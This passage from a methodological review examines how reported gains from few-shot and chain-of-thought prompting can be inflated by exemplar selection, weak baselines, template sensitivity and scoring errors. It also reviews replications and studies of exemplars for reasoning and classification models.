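| Standard deviation | 6.81 | | 5.67 | |

*Scores in percent. Gains are in percentage points over the zero-shot prompt.*

A paper that had used only exemplar 1 would have reported a 16-point gain on NExT-QA. To test whether the average gain could be due to chance in the draw of exemplars, divide it by its standard error:

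standard error = 6.81 / √5 = 3.05

t = (60.99 − 55.11) / 3.05 = 1.93

With only five draws, t has to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.126, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from −2.6 to 14.3 points. One-shot prompting may well help on this benchmark, but five draws are too few to establish it.

How much should the best of five draws stand out by luck? Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution. The probability that all five standardized scores are below z is Φ(z)⁵, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. The expected value of the highest is therefore

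∫ z × 5φ(z)Φ(z)⁴ dz = 1.163 standard deviations

With a standard deviation of 6.81 points, the best of five exemplars would be expected to score 7.9 points above the mean, and so to show a gain of that size even if one-shot prompting made no difference on average. The actual best was 10.2 points above the mean.

The researchers did not pick exemplar 1 for its score, since it came from their pilot run. But a pilot that gains 16 points is more likely to become a paper than one that loses two, and this has much the same effect as picking the exemplar with the best score.

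Scores on the validation and test questions differed by at most two points in every condition, so exemplar 1 must also have been the best on the validation questions. A researcher who had chosen it there could honestly report that this prompt scores 71% on NExT-QA, and new questions would be enough to check that claim. The result would not support the broader claim that one-shot prompting adds 16 points, because that claim is about exemplars in general and has to be tested with new exemplars.

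Exemplar 1 did worse than no exemplar on MSVD-QA. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that exemplars with multi-word answers lead the model to write longer answers, which suits NExT-QA's reference answers but not MSVD-QA's, which are single words. The scores are acceptance rates from a judge that saw the same exemplars, so some of the spread may also come from the judging.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least four draws. Four draws can reveal a large spread but are too few to measure a modest gain. With a standard deviation of 6.81, the confidence interval from four draws would extend almost 11 points on either side of the mean. Detecting a true gain of 5.88 points four times out of five would take about 13 draws.

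### The best of several prompts

Statisticians call the bias from reporting the highest of several test scores the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the overstatement when the highest-scoring of K candidates is chosen on a fresh set of questions:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.163 for K = 5), and h² is the share of the variance in measured gains that reflects real differences between the candidates. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of four points and half their variance is due to chance, the top scorer of five candidates looks 2.3 points better than it is, on average.

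A similar bias arises with a single prompt if researchers publish only when it beats the baseline. Suppose a technique lowers accuracy by three points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of three points. The technique will appear to help in about 16% of studies, and the measured gain in those studies will average about 1.6 points, which is 4.6 points above the true effect.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much of a reported gain could come from selection. They had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic using 36 alternative prompts, most of them from automatic optimizers. For each prompt, they averaged the model's accuracy over the two classes within each identity group and took the lowest group's result as the score.

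The best of the 36 prompts beat the original by 1.9 points. To estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce, Marchenko and Somov resampled the test comments 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt had a true advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so 1.9 points is less than we would expect from the best of 36 equally good prompts. On another of their benchmarks, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt passed this test.

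Some gains that passed the statistical checks did not carry over to other models. Four optimized prompts significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on the group where it had originally been lowest. None of these gains held on GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made results significantly worse on at least one of those models.

According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a separate test set keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the final score, which can happen even when the model's weights never change. Chen and colleagues' main results have this problem because they list each dataset's highest one-shot test score.

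When there is too little data for a large separate test set, researchers can split the data repeatedly. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first fix a shortlist of prompts. In each split, they use some of the questions to set each prompt's weight and the rest to compute the score. The final estimate is the average over the splits. In their experiments, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one.

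### The labeled data behind a few-shot prompt

Even a clean test score can mislead readers about how much labeled data a method needs. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that a prompt with five exemplars isn't "few-shot" if the researchers chose it using hundreds of other labeled examples. Those examples could have trained a conventional classifier, so the fair comparison is with a classifier trained on the same total number of examples. In the health-advice study, each few-shot prompt showed only three labeled sentences, but the development set for structured abstracts contained about 1,200.

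Perez and colleagues tested ways to choose a prompt wording when the five exemplars are the only labeled data. They used nine language models, up to the largest GPT-3, and a benchmark of facts covering 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. Each relation had about 12 candidate wordings. To choose between them, they hid one exemplar at a time and measured how well the model predicted its answer from the other four. They also tried predicting each exemplar from the ones before it.

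The selected wordings scored five to seven points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most of the models, the selected wording beat a random one only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 labeled examples brought no consistent improvement.

The gap of five to seven points is probably a little too large. Perez and colleagues identified the best wording by its test accuracy on about 120 questions per relation, and picking the top scorer this way inflates its score (the winner's curse). They compared wordings rather than exemplar sets, but choosing an exemplar set from a few labeled examples should be at least as hard as choosing a wording, because every example shown in the prompt leaves one fewer for testing it.

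They recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and how they chose between them, count validation examples as part of the data used, and state how many times they ran the test. They also warn against reusing prompts that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. This warning could apply to the many chain-of-thought papers that reuse published exemplars, though Wei and colleagues said they had not tuned their basic math prompt.

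### A weaker baseline

A new method looks better if its inventors tune its prompt but not the baseline's. For example, Fu and colleagues' 18-point gain on MathQA shrinks to about seven points when the baseline uses random exemplars from MathQA instead of its original ones.

Prompt formatting can produce gaps of this size. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 open models on four text-classification datasets under direct prompting. They varied only the template, the words and separators around each exemplar, such as "Review: … Sentiment: …" with a line break or a space between the parts. On a topic-classification task with four exemplars, Llama 2 70B averaged 60% with a standard deviation of five points, and Falcon 7B averaged 49% with a standard deviation of 18. With some templates, even strong models did no better than guessing.

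Voronov and colleagues then compared published methods over the same random templates. One method, which uses a trained topic model to choose exemplars, beat random exemplars on average in most cases, but its scores varied widely between templates. Another, which retrieves similar sentences and gives them random labels, was more consistent but did worse than random exemplars. The original papers had each used their own template. However, Voronov and colleagues also read off the model's answer differently than the original papers did, which could explain some of the disagreement.

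Tuning one template and using it for every model doesn't solve the problem, because the best templates differ between models. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the ten best of 30 templates and divided the number on both lists by the number on either list. Two unrelated rankings would give an overlap of about 0.2, and only a few pairs exceeded 0.5. Averaging the model's label probabilities over five templates worked better. For Llama 2 70B on movie reviews, it raised accuracy from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to one, but took five times the computation.

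With newer models, the baseline may already include chain-of-thought reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks only for an answer. Nothing prevented this in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined. They compared a requested baseline, where the prompt asks for the answer alone, with a forced baseline, where the researchers begin the answer for the model and stop it after 16 tokens.

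On competition math problems, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from CoT prompting when compared with its requested answers and 16.0 points when compared with its forced answers. Of the requested answers, 79% ran past 16 tokens. Across 29 smaller open models, switching the baseline changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs.

The choice of baseline even changed whether exemplars appeared to help or hurt. Ariel and colleagues put five solved GSM8K problems, with answers but no rationales, before each question. This lowered accuracy by 5.67 points within the requested baseline and raised it by 2.87 points within the forced one. The models copied the answer-only format, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the exemplars removed reasoning that had been helping the models.

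Few-shot CoT papers usually compare against a prompt whose exemplars show only answers. If a model reasons without being asked, these exemplars can lower its accuracy by suppressing that reasoning, so part of the reported gain may come from recovering the lost accuracy. A baseline that lets the model reason freely is not right for every purpose either, because a user who asks for only the answer will get one without reasoning.

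Templates mattered much less in Ariel and colleagues' study than in Voronov and colleagues' tests. Ariel and colleagues averaged each model's gain over 24 random templates. On the three main benchmarks, two templates under the same baseline gave the same result for which of two models gained more in 92% to 96% of pairs. These were zero-shot CoT gains, mostly on math and logic, where gains are large.

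### Which tasks gain from reasoning

A good first check on a reported gain is to look at the kind of task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons of CoT and direct prompting from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking coin flips, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without it.

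A collection of published results inherits any inflation in the individual papers, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, and found the same pattern. On the 13 datasets about knowledge, common sense and less formal reasoning, they compared 182 combinations of model and dataset, using a strict significance threshold because there were so many comparisons. CoT prompting helped significantly in 59 combinations, 26 of which were on two versions of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The gain on MMLU came mainly from math questions. On the original version, up to 95% of it came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

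Text classification is mostly among the tasks that gained little from CoT prompting. If the average gain on these tasks is less than a point, a reported gain of ten points is a reason to check the exemplars and the baseline, since changing one exemplar can move the score by that much. The gain could still be real, as scores on StrategyQA improved significantly for ten of the 14 models.

Sprague and colleagues add that CoT prompting uses more computation than answering directly, so a fair baseline would use the same amount, for instance by combining direct answers from several prompts. This matters even more for self-consistency decoding, where researchers may compare 40 sampled rationales with one greedy answer.

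### Replications and the reply that models have changed

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to replicate five prompting results on six models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. They chose 150 questions from each of five benchmarks and checked by hand that the questions were sound. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy by an average of 36% in the original 2022 study, but by an average of 0% in the replication.

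Vaugrante and colleagues tried to replicate the gains from EmotionPrompting, which adds a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" to the question. Its inventors tried 11 such sentences and claimed a relative improvement of 115% on one benchmark with the best one. Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the inventors' figures over all 11 sentences and found an improvement of 4.4% on that benchmark. In their replication, the improvement was 1%, which was not statistically significant. The gain from another technique, repeating the question, replicated only on the two Llama 3 models.

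The usual reply is that newer models differ from those first tested. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest this for CoT prompting, because developers may have trained recent models to reason by default. The response lengths support this explanation, since GPT-4o's answers averaged 931 characters with the added sentence and 531 without it, which still leaves plenty of room for reasoning. Ariel and colleagues' results suggest that a baseline that already includes reasoning can hide a large benefit. The replication therefore shows that the sentence added little, but not that reasoning doesn't help.

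The replication could also have missed moderate effects. With 150 questions for each model and benchmark, the standard error of a difference between two scores around 80% is about 4.6 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples. The researchers' tests appear to treat them that way, but both runs used the same questions, so a paired test would have been more sensitive.

Replications from 2026 support part of the reply. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, repeated a code generation study on older and newer models from three families, using 195 programming tasks and few-shot prompts with two exemplars.

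| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | +8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | +2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | +7.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | +1.7 |

*Tasks solved out of 195, averaged over three runs.*

The benefit of exemplars shrank between the two GPT models but not between the two Mistral models. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of prompting techniques changes differently in each family as newer models are released. They also write that the Qwen models continue to benefit substantially from exemplars, but the counts don't support this, since Qwen2 lost four tasks with exemplars and Qwen2.5 gained fewer than two. Most of these differences are small enough that another pair of exemplars might change them.

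The original study and Rudyk and colleagues both tested GPT-4o on the same 195 tasks. The original study reported a zero-shot score of 47.7% and a few-shot score of 51.6%, while Rudyk and colleagues got 42.3% and 43.6%. The gain from exemplars fell from 3.9 points to 1.3 even though the model name was the same, but OpenAI may have changed the model behind that name.

Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Next Model?*, tested how quickly gains become irrelevant. They took 35 techniques from a 2026 software engineering conference and gave each technique's task to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in one automatically generated prompt with at least one example. This approach beat between 13 and 22 of the 35 techniques. The researchers did not rerun the techniques on the newer model, so the result doesn't show that the original gains were false.

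The reply about newer models is often correct, but it doesn't restore confidence in the original results, because a replication that finds no gain on a new model can't show whether the technique stopped helping or the first study reported a prompt that scored well by chance. Repeating the original experiment on the original model with new exemplars would distinguish the two, but none of these replications did so.

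### A design that isolates the effect of the label

A study of exemplar labels has to average out the effects of individual exemplars' wording and separate the effect of order from that of class. The following design does this for a three-class task, such as the health-advice task, using ten exemplars per class, each with a rationale. Preparing all 30 would take roughly five hours at Chen and colleagues' rate of half an hour for three or four exemplars.

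| Prompt | Exemplar sets | Orders | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | none | none | 1 |
| One exemplar | 10 for each class | 1 | 30 |
| Three exemplars of the same class | 10 for each class | 1 | 30 |
| One exemplar of each class | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | | | 121 |

The one-shot prompts measure the effect of an exemplar's class, averaged over wording, as Dikaios and colleagues did for prompts without rationales. The prompts with three exemplars of the same class, which the health-advice study lacked, separate the effect of adding exemplars from the effect of covering more classes. The ten sets from a single class must share some exemplars, so they are less independent than the one-shot draws. Running all six orders puts each class last equally often, which separates the effect of recency from the effect of class.

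If macro-F1 varies between exemplars as much as the scores on NExT-QA did, with a standard deviation of 6.81 points, then with ten exemplars per class the difference between two class averages has a standard error of 6.81 × √(2/10), or about three points. Ten exemplars would then usually be enough to detect a difference of nine points, the smallest gap that Chen and colleagues found between the best and worst class on any dataset. Detecting smaller differences would require more exemplars, and adding test questions would not make up for having too few.

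The researcher should use development data to choose the instructions, the answer format and the rule for extracting answers, then run all 121 prompts once on the test set. With 200 test sentences per class, the standard error of each class's recall would be about three points, and the run would require 72,600 answers. Precision depends on how common each class is, so the researcher should reweight a balanced test set to the real class proportions before computing macro-F1.

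Per-class recall and precision can distinguish between effects of an exemplar that macro-F1 alone can't separate. If a "strong advice" exemplar biases the model toward its label, recall will rise for strong advice and fall for the other classes. If its wording merely confuses the model, recall may fall with no gain for strong advice. An exemplar could also raise recall by teaching the model to recognize strong advice, but then precision for that class should hold up, whereas bias toward the label would add false positives.

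The analysis should treat each exemplar as one observation, giving ten per class. Treating all 72,600 answers as independent would make almost any difference between classes look significant, even if it came from one odd exemplar. The report should give the mean, standard deviation and range of macro-F1 and of each class's recall over the draws.

Running the same prompts without rationales brings the total to 242. This gives the baseline the same exemplars and the same effort, and shows whether written reasoning weakens the influence of the labels. Because models may reason even when the prompt contains no rationales, the researcher should also report the share of long answers in the baseline, as Ariel and colleagues recommend. Each draw can use a different template without adding runs, so that the spread includes the effect of formatting. A second model would double the number of answers,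 but Marchenko and Somov's failed transfers suggest that a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

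## Do exemplars still matter for current models?

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models used in the early measurements. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeated some of the tests on stronger models, the newest being Gemini 3 Flash, which is about a year old. Strong models no longer gained much from exemplars on math problems. Exemplars still changed scores considerably on classification tasks, raising some and lowering others. The results for reasoning models conflict.

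### A scoring error that made exemplars look useful

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* compared few-shot with zero-shot CoT prompting on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. The models were mostly open ones from 2024, including the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`. In the main GSM8K comparison, the few-shot prompts added the eight exemplars that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022.

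The exemplars seemed to raise accuracy on GSM8K because of how answers were scored. The scoring script, from the widely used evaluation package OpenCompass, took the last number in a model's output as its answer. If a model correctly wrote that a farmer earns `\boxed{18}` dollars from her 9 eggs, the script would extract 9 and mark the answer wrong. Models that had seen the exemplars tended to finish with a sentence such as "The answer is 18", so the script extracted the right number.

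When the researchers changed the scoring script to read the number in the box, zero-shot CoT prompting beat all the few-shot prompts. They corrected only the zero-shot scores in this first comparison, which made it uneven, but they used the corrected script for every prompt in the later comparisons.

They also used the old script to test which part of an exemplar had helped. They replaced the question in each exemplar with "xxx", then the reasoning too, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage, and with everything masked it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. The closing phrase raised accuracy even when the exemplar contained no problem and no reasoning, as one would expect if the exemplars mainly taught the model where to put its answer.

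### Better exemplars, and damaged ones

With the scoring corrected, the researchers gave each model eight exemplars chosen at random or by one of six selection methods, including Fu and colleagues' preference for long rationales. On strong models, the selected exemplars did about as well as zero-shot CoT prompting or worse. Fu and colleagues' method did better in a few GSM8K tests, but only by about 0.2 points, or three problems out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot prompts they tried with Qwen2.5 models scored lower than the zero-shot prompt.

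Exemplars still helped older and weaker models. They clearly raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, but not of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is much smaller than the first two. A model's training therefore seems to matter more than its size. The researchers suspect that newer models have seen so many worked solutions in training that they no longer need any in the prompt.

To test whether the traditional exemplars were too simple for strong models, the researchers replaced them with solutions by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These solutions generally worked better than the traditional exemplars, but they beat the zero-shot prompt in only a few cases, such as Qwen2.5 72B on MATH with six Qwen2.5-Max solutions.

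The researchers also damaged the exemplars by masking half the words, shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". In most settings accuracy hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 72B did as well or slightly better with half the words masked. In 2022, by contrast, putting the numbers and wording of the rationales out of order lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K by about 25 points.

To explain this, the researchers looked at attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. In Qwen2.5 7B, the exemplars' tokens received little weight compared with the instruction and the test question, and the researchers concluded that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. The charts are weaker evidence for this than the results with damaged exemplars, because they use a logarithmic scale with 0.0006 in the middle. A thousand exemplar tokens with that weight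 would together receive more than half of the attention.

The reported error counts also suggest that the exemplars affected the models' answers. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors with the zero-shot prompt and 182 with eight exemplars, so its accuracy was about 86% either way. But it missed only 91 problems under both prompts. It missed another 92 only without exemplars, and another 91 only with them.

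So adding the exemplars left the total almost the same but changed whether the answer was right on 183 problems, or 14% of the test. A user who always knew which prompt to trust would have reached 93%. These changes matter to someone who needs the right answer to a particular question. Some of them might have followed from any edit to the prompt, though, and the researchers didn't test this by comparing two wordings of the zero-shot prompt.

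The experiments cover only mathematics, and none of the models answering the questions was a reasoning model. The researchers ran each prompt once, with the model always choosing the most likely token, and reported no standard deviations, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### Exemplars for reasoning models

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an automatic check found its final answer correct. The technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), warns that few-shot prompting of R1 "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and the output format without exemplars. DeepSeek also converted the few-shot prompts of three standard benchmarks to zero-shot before testing R1.

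According to *From Harm to Help*, OpenAI's guide for its o-series reasoning models recommends avoiding CoT prompts. This is slightly different from avoiding exemplars, because telling a reasoning model to think step by step is redundant, but an exemplar can also show what kind of answer the user wants.

*From Harm to Help* tested DeepSeek's warning under conditions that should have favored exemplars. For each test question, the researchers retrieved the most similar exemplars from 114,000 problems with high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They used five reasoning models: three sizes of Qwen3 and two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. The tests were GPQA Diamond and the 2025 AIME, a US high-school math competition.

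Adding exemplars lowered every model's accuracy on both tests, and adding more lowered it further. On AIME, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, one exemplar lowered it by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its figures are rough, but a drop for all five models is unlikely to be due to chance.

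Sometimes a model copied steps from an exemplar because the two questions looked alike, as in the earlier example about the digits 1 to 8. In other cases it failed to use a method from the exemplar that would have helped. In one published example, the exemplar turned a rule about neighbors into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. The test question was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair has two chosen neighbors, so three chairs in a row can't all be chosen. The model skipped the listing step and ruled out any two adjacent chairs, which is a stricter condition.

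As a remedy, the researchers then removed the exemplar after the model had written its reasoning but before it answered. This did better than the ordinary one-exemplar prompt but worse than using no exemplar. In the notation used earlier, they replaced p(y | E, x, r) with p(y | x, r), so the improvement measures the harm the exemplar did at the final step. The remaining loss presumably came through the reasoning. The same procedure could separate the two routes by which class labels might act, though the researchers tested only the effect on accuracy.

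A more elaborate version made the exemplars helpful. The model first lists how the exemplar's question resembles and differs from the new one. It uses that list and the exemplar's solution to work out which techniques carry over, then solves the new question without seeing the exemplar's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48%, but o1-mini gained only 2.7 points, less than one problem. The method takes several model calls per question, so a user who pastes a solved example into a prompt shouldn't expect the same benefit.

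### A study that found the opposite

In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave seven reasoning models five exemplars with rationales on six math datasets. Few-shot CoT beat the question alone in 33 of the 42 model-dataset combinations. Two of the seven were DeepSeek's 7B and 32B models, which had done worse with exemplars in *From Harm to Help*.

The most likely explanation is the baseline. DeepSeek published its own zero-shot scores for the same models on the 2024 AIME, and they are far higher than the ones that Ge and colleagues measured:

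| Model | Bare question | One exemplar | Five exemplars | DeepSeek's zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 55.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 6.7 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 69.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 10.0 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 72.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 36.7 | not listed | 23.3 | 50.4 |

*Accuracy in percent on AIME 2024. The first three columns of scores are from Ge and colleagues.*

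Ge and colleagues put the word "Question" before each problem and "Answer" after it, and had the model always choose the most likely token. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead, because it had found that models with long outputs repeat themselves more when they always choose the most likely token.

Repetition could explain another of their findings. They counted reflective phrases such as "Wait" and found that the 32B model used an average of 414 per AIME question, which they call overthinking. With five exemplars, the average fell to 2.6. Hundreds of such phrases on one question look more like a model stuck in a loop than one checking its work. The exemplars had short solutions, and the model may have avoided the loop by imitating them. Even so, its best score with exemplars was 16 points below DeepSeek's score without any.

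The Llama-based 8B model also fits this explanation. Its prompt marked the question and answer as turns by a user and an assistant, and it had the best zero-exemplar scores of DeepSeek's five models on the three harder datasets. Five exemplars lowered its accuracy from 36.7% to 23.3% on AIME and from 62.5% to 50.0% on AMC, another competition, but raised it slightly on MATH, from 64.3% to 66.7%. Exemplars mostly helped where zero-exemplar accuracy was poor.

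Ge and colleagues also recommend using exactly one exemplar. With one to five exemplars, the 32B model answered 17, 12, 9, 13 and 13 of 30 AIME problems correctly. Each score has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and Ge and colleagues don't report trying different exemplars at each count, so the first exemplar may simply have been a good one.

Exemplars can also help with less familiar kinds of reasoning. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested whether models could find the hypotheses that best explain observations about a hierarchy of categories. Eight exemplars with rationales improved results on hierarchies three and four levels high when the exemplars were as complex as the test question. Exemplars with only one level did not improve results significantly. Models have probably seen far fewer worked solutions to such puzzles than to school math problems,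 so they may have had more to learn from the exemplars.

### Classification

The people who label a dataset decide where "positive" ends and "strongly positive" begins. A model can't work out that boundary by reasoning alone, so the user has to describe it or show it through exemplars. This makes the case for exemplars stronger in classification. The three studies below all included exemplars from every category, but none put rationales in them, as far as their published prompts and descriptions show.

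Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, had models sort Amazon reviews into five classes from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive". They drew the exemplars at random but made sure every class appeared.

| Exemplars | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill 32B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
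| 10 | 79.7 | 73.1 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| 20 | 84.4 | 73.3 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| 30 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 79.5 | 80.6 |
| 40 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 86.6 | 79.7 |
| 50 | 82.6 | 79.3 | 81.7 | 81.3 |

*Accuracy in percent on about 550 Amazon reviews.*

All seven models in the study did better with 30 exemplars than with none, but four did worse with five exemplars, one per class, than with none. DeepSeek-R1 gained 14.5 points from 30 exemplars, although its developer had warned against few-shot prompts. That warning may apply mostly to math and science problems, where the model has nothing to learn about the labels.

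The size of the gains is uncertain. Huang and Wang had no development set, so they picked the best number of exemplars from the test scores, which inflates the peak scores. They also tested only one random set of exemplars of each size. R1 classified 48 fewer reviews correctly with 50 exemplars than with 30, a drop of almost nine points, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test reviews. Either the extra exemplars hurt accuracy, or the set of 30 happened to be unusually good.

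Their headline claim, that R1 needs only an eighth as many exemplars as GPT-4o, has the same problem. It comes from movie reviews, where R1 reached 99.3% with five exemplars and GPT-4o reached the same score with 40. That score means three errors in 434 reviews, so one or two reviews could change which number of exemplars appears best.

Many of the errors that Huang and Wang counted were between neighboring sentiment classes. GPT-4o classified 39 of the 339 "strongly positive" reviews as "positive", but no "positive" reviews as "strongly positive". R1 made 18 errors of the first kind and 8 of the second.

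### When exemplars changed the bias

Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, asked models whether a medical paper's abstract reports a relationship between a given pathogen and a given disease. About 30% of the 994 abstracts reported one. The prompts contained zero, three or six exemplars. In a separate test, they told the model to reason step by step and gave it no exemplars.

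| Model | Type | No exemplars | Three | Six | Zero-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | General | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Small | General | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | Reasoning | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Reasoning | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

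*Macro-F1.*

In a study by Khalid and colleagues, six exemplars lowered macro-F1 for ten of the eleven general models and raised it for four of the five reasoning models. The gains contrast with math studies that found exemplars harmful to reasoning models. Khalid and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently benefited and call R1-Distill-Qwen 32B a partial exception, but its macro-F1 fell by 0.15, one of the larger drops in the study.

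Adding exemplars mostly changed how often the general models answered "relationship". Llama 3.1 70B gave that answer for about 60% of the abstracts with no exemplars and for nearly 80% with six. It found almost all the true relationships in both cases, so the extra positive answers were nearly all wrong. With exemplars, QwQ-32B improved on both classes, finding 88% of the relationships instead of 79% and rejecting 74% of the unrelated pairs instead of 63%. This is what we would expect if the exemplars had taught it the criterion and not just a preference for one label.

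Khalid and colleagues balanced the exemplars across abstracts with a spurious relation, a nonsignificant relation, and a significant relation. This may not have balanced the two answer labels. Under their labeling rules, an abstract counts as "relationship" if it focuses on the link between the pathogen and the disease, so abstracts with a nonsignificant relation could qualify. In that case, two-thirds of the exemplars had the label "relationship", which could explain some of the extra positive answers. The three categories cover only 13% of the dataset, so most abstracts were unlike any exemplar.

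Judging by their running times, the reasoning models may also have gained because they wrote long rationales only when the prompt contained exemplars. QwQ-32B averaged 0.3 seconds per abstract without exemplars and 15 seconds with six, and R1-Distill-Llama 70B went from 0.3 to 20 seconds. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.4 to only 1.9. More reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the step-by-step instruction also slowed R1-Distill-Llama 70B, to 12 seconds, and lowered its score.

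The labels are uncertain. When a second person relabeled 200 abstracts, the two annotators agreed on only 75% of them, so part of what a model can learn from exemplars in this task is one annotator's judgment.

### A small test on newer models

Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, tested Gemini 3 Flash and Coteach, a tool for math teachers built on Anthropic's Claude. The models sorted school math tasks into four categories by how much thinking they demand, from memorization to "doing mathematics". Both prompts contained a written guide to the categories, and the few-shot version added two exemplars of each category.

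With exemplars, Gemini classified 8 of the 12 test tasks correctly instead of 7, and Coteach 9 instead of 6. Gemini gained two tasks it had missed without exemplars and lost one, while Coteach gained three and lost none. If exemplars made no difference and each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, Coteach's three changes would all be gains about one time in eight. The few-shot prompt also presented the guide in a different file format, so the exemplars were not the only change.

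Fox and colleagues had run the same tasks without exemplars seven weeks earlier. Coteach scored 9 of 12 in that run, so whatever changed in the product during those weeks lowered its score by as much as the exemplars raised it. Gemini scored 7 both times, but after its update from version 2.5 to version 3 it got three tasks wrong that it had previously got right, and three right that it had previously got wrong. As with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the overall score hid changes in individual answers.

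The exemplars did not help with the hardest boundary. Gemini misclassified all three "doing mathematics" tasks with exemplars in the prompt, though it had got one right without them. That category is defined by the absence of a standard procedure, but Fox and colleagues suggest that the models relied on surface features of the text. The exemplars gave only the task and its category, without a rationale that could have made this absence clear.

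### No test of the exemplar's class

None of these three classification studies changed an exemplar's class while keeping the number of exemplars fixed. All three included every category in every few-shot prompt, which is sensible for a user but means they did not measure the effect of a single class.

Dikaios, Ahmad, Xu and their colleagues varied the class or the label balance of their exemplars, but those exemplars had no rationales. No study described here has repeated Chen and colleagues' one-shot comparison on a reasoning model.
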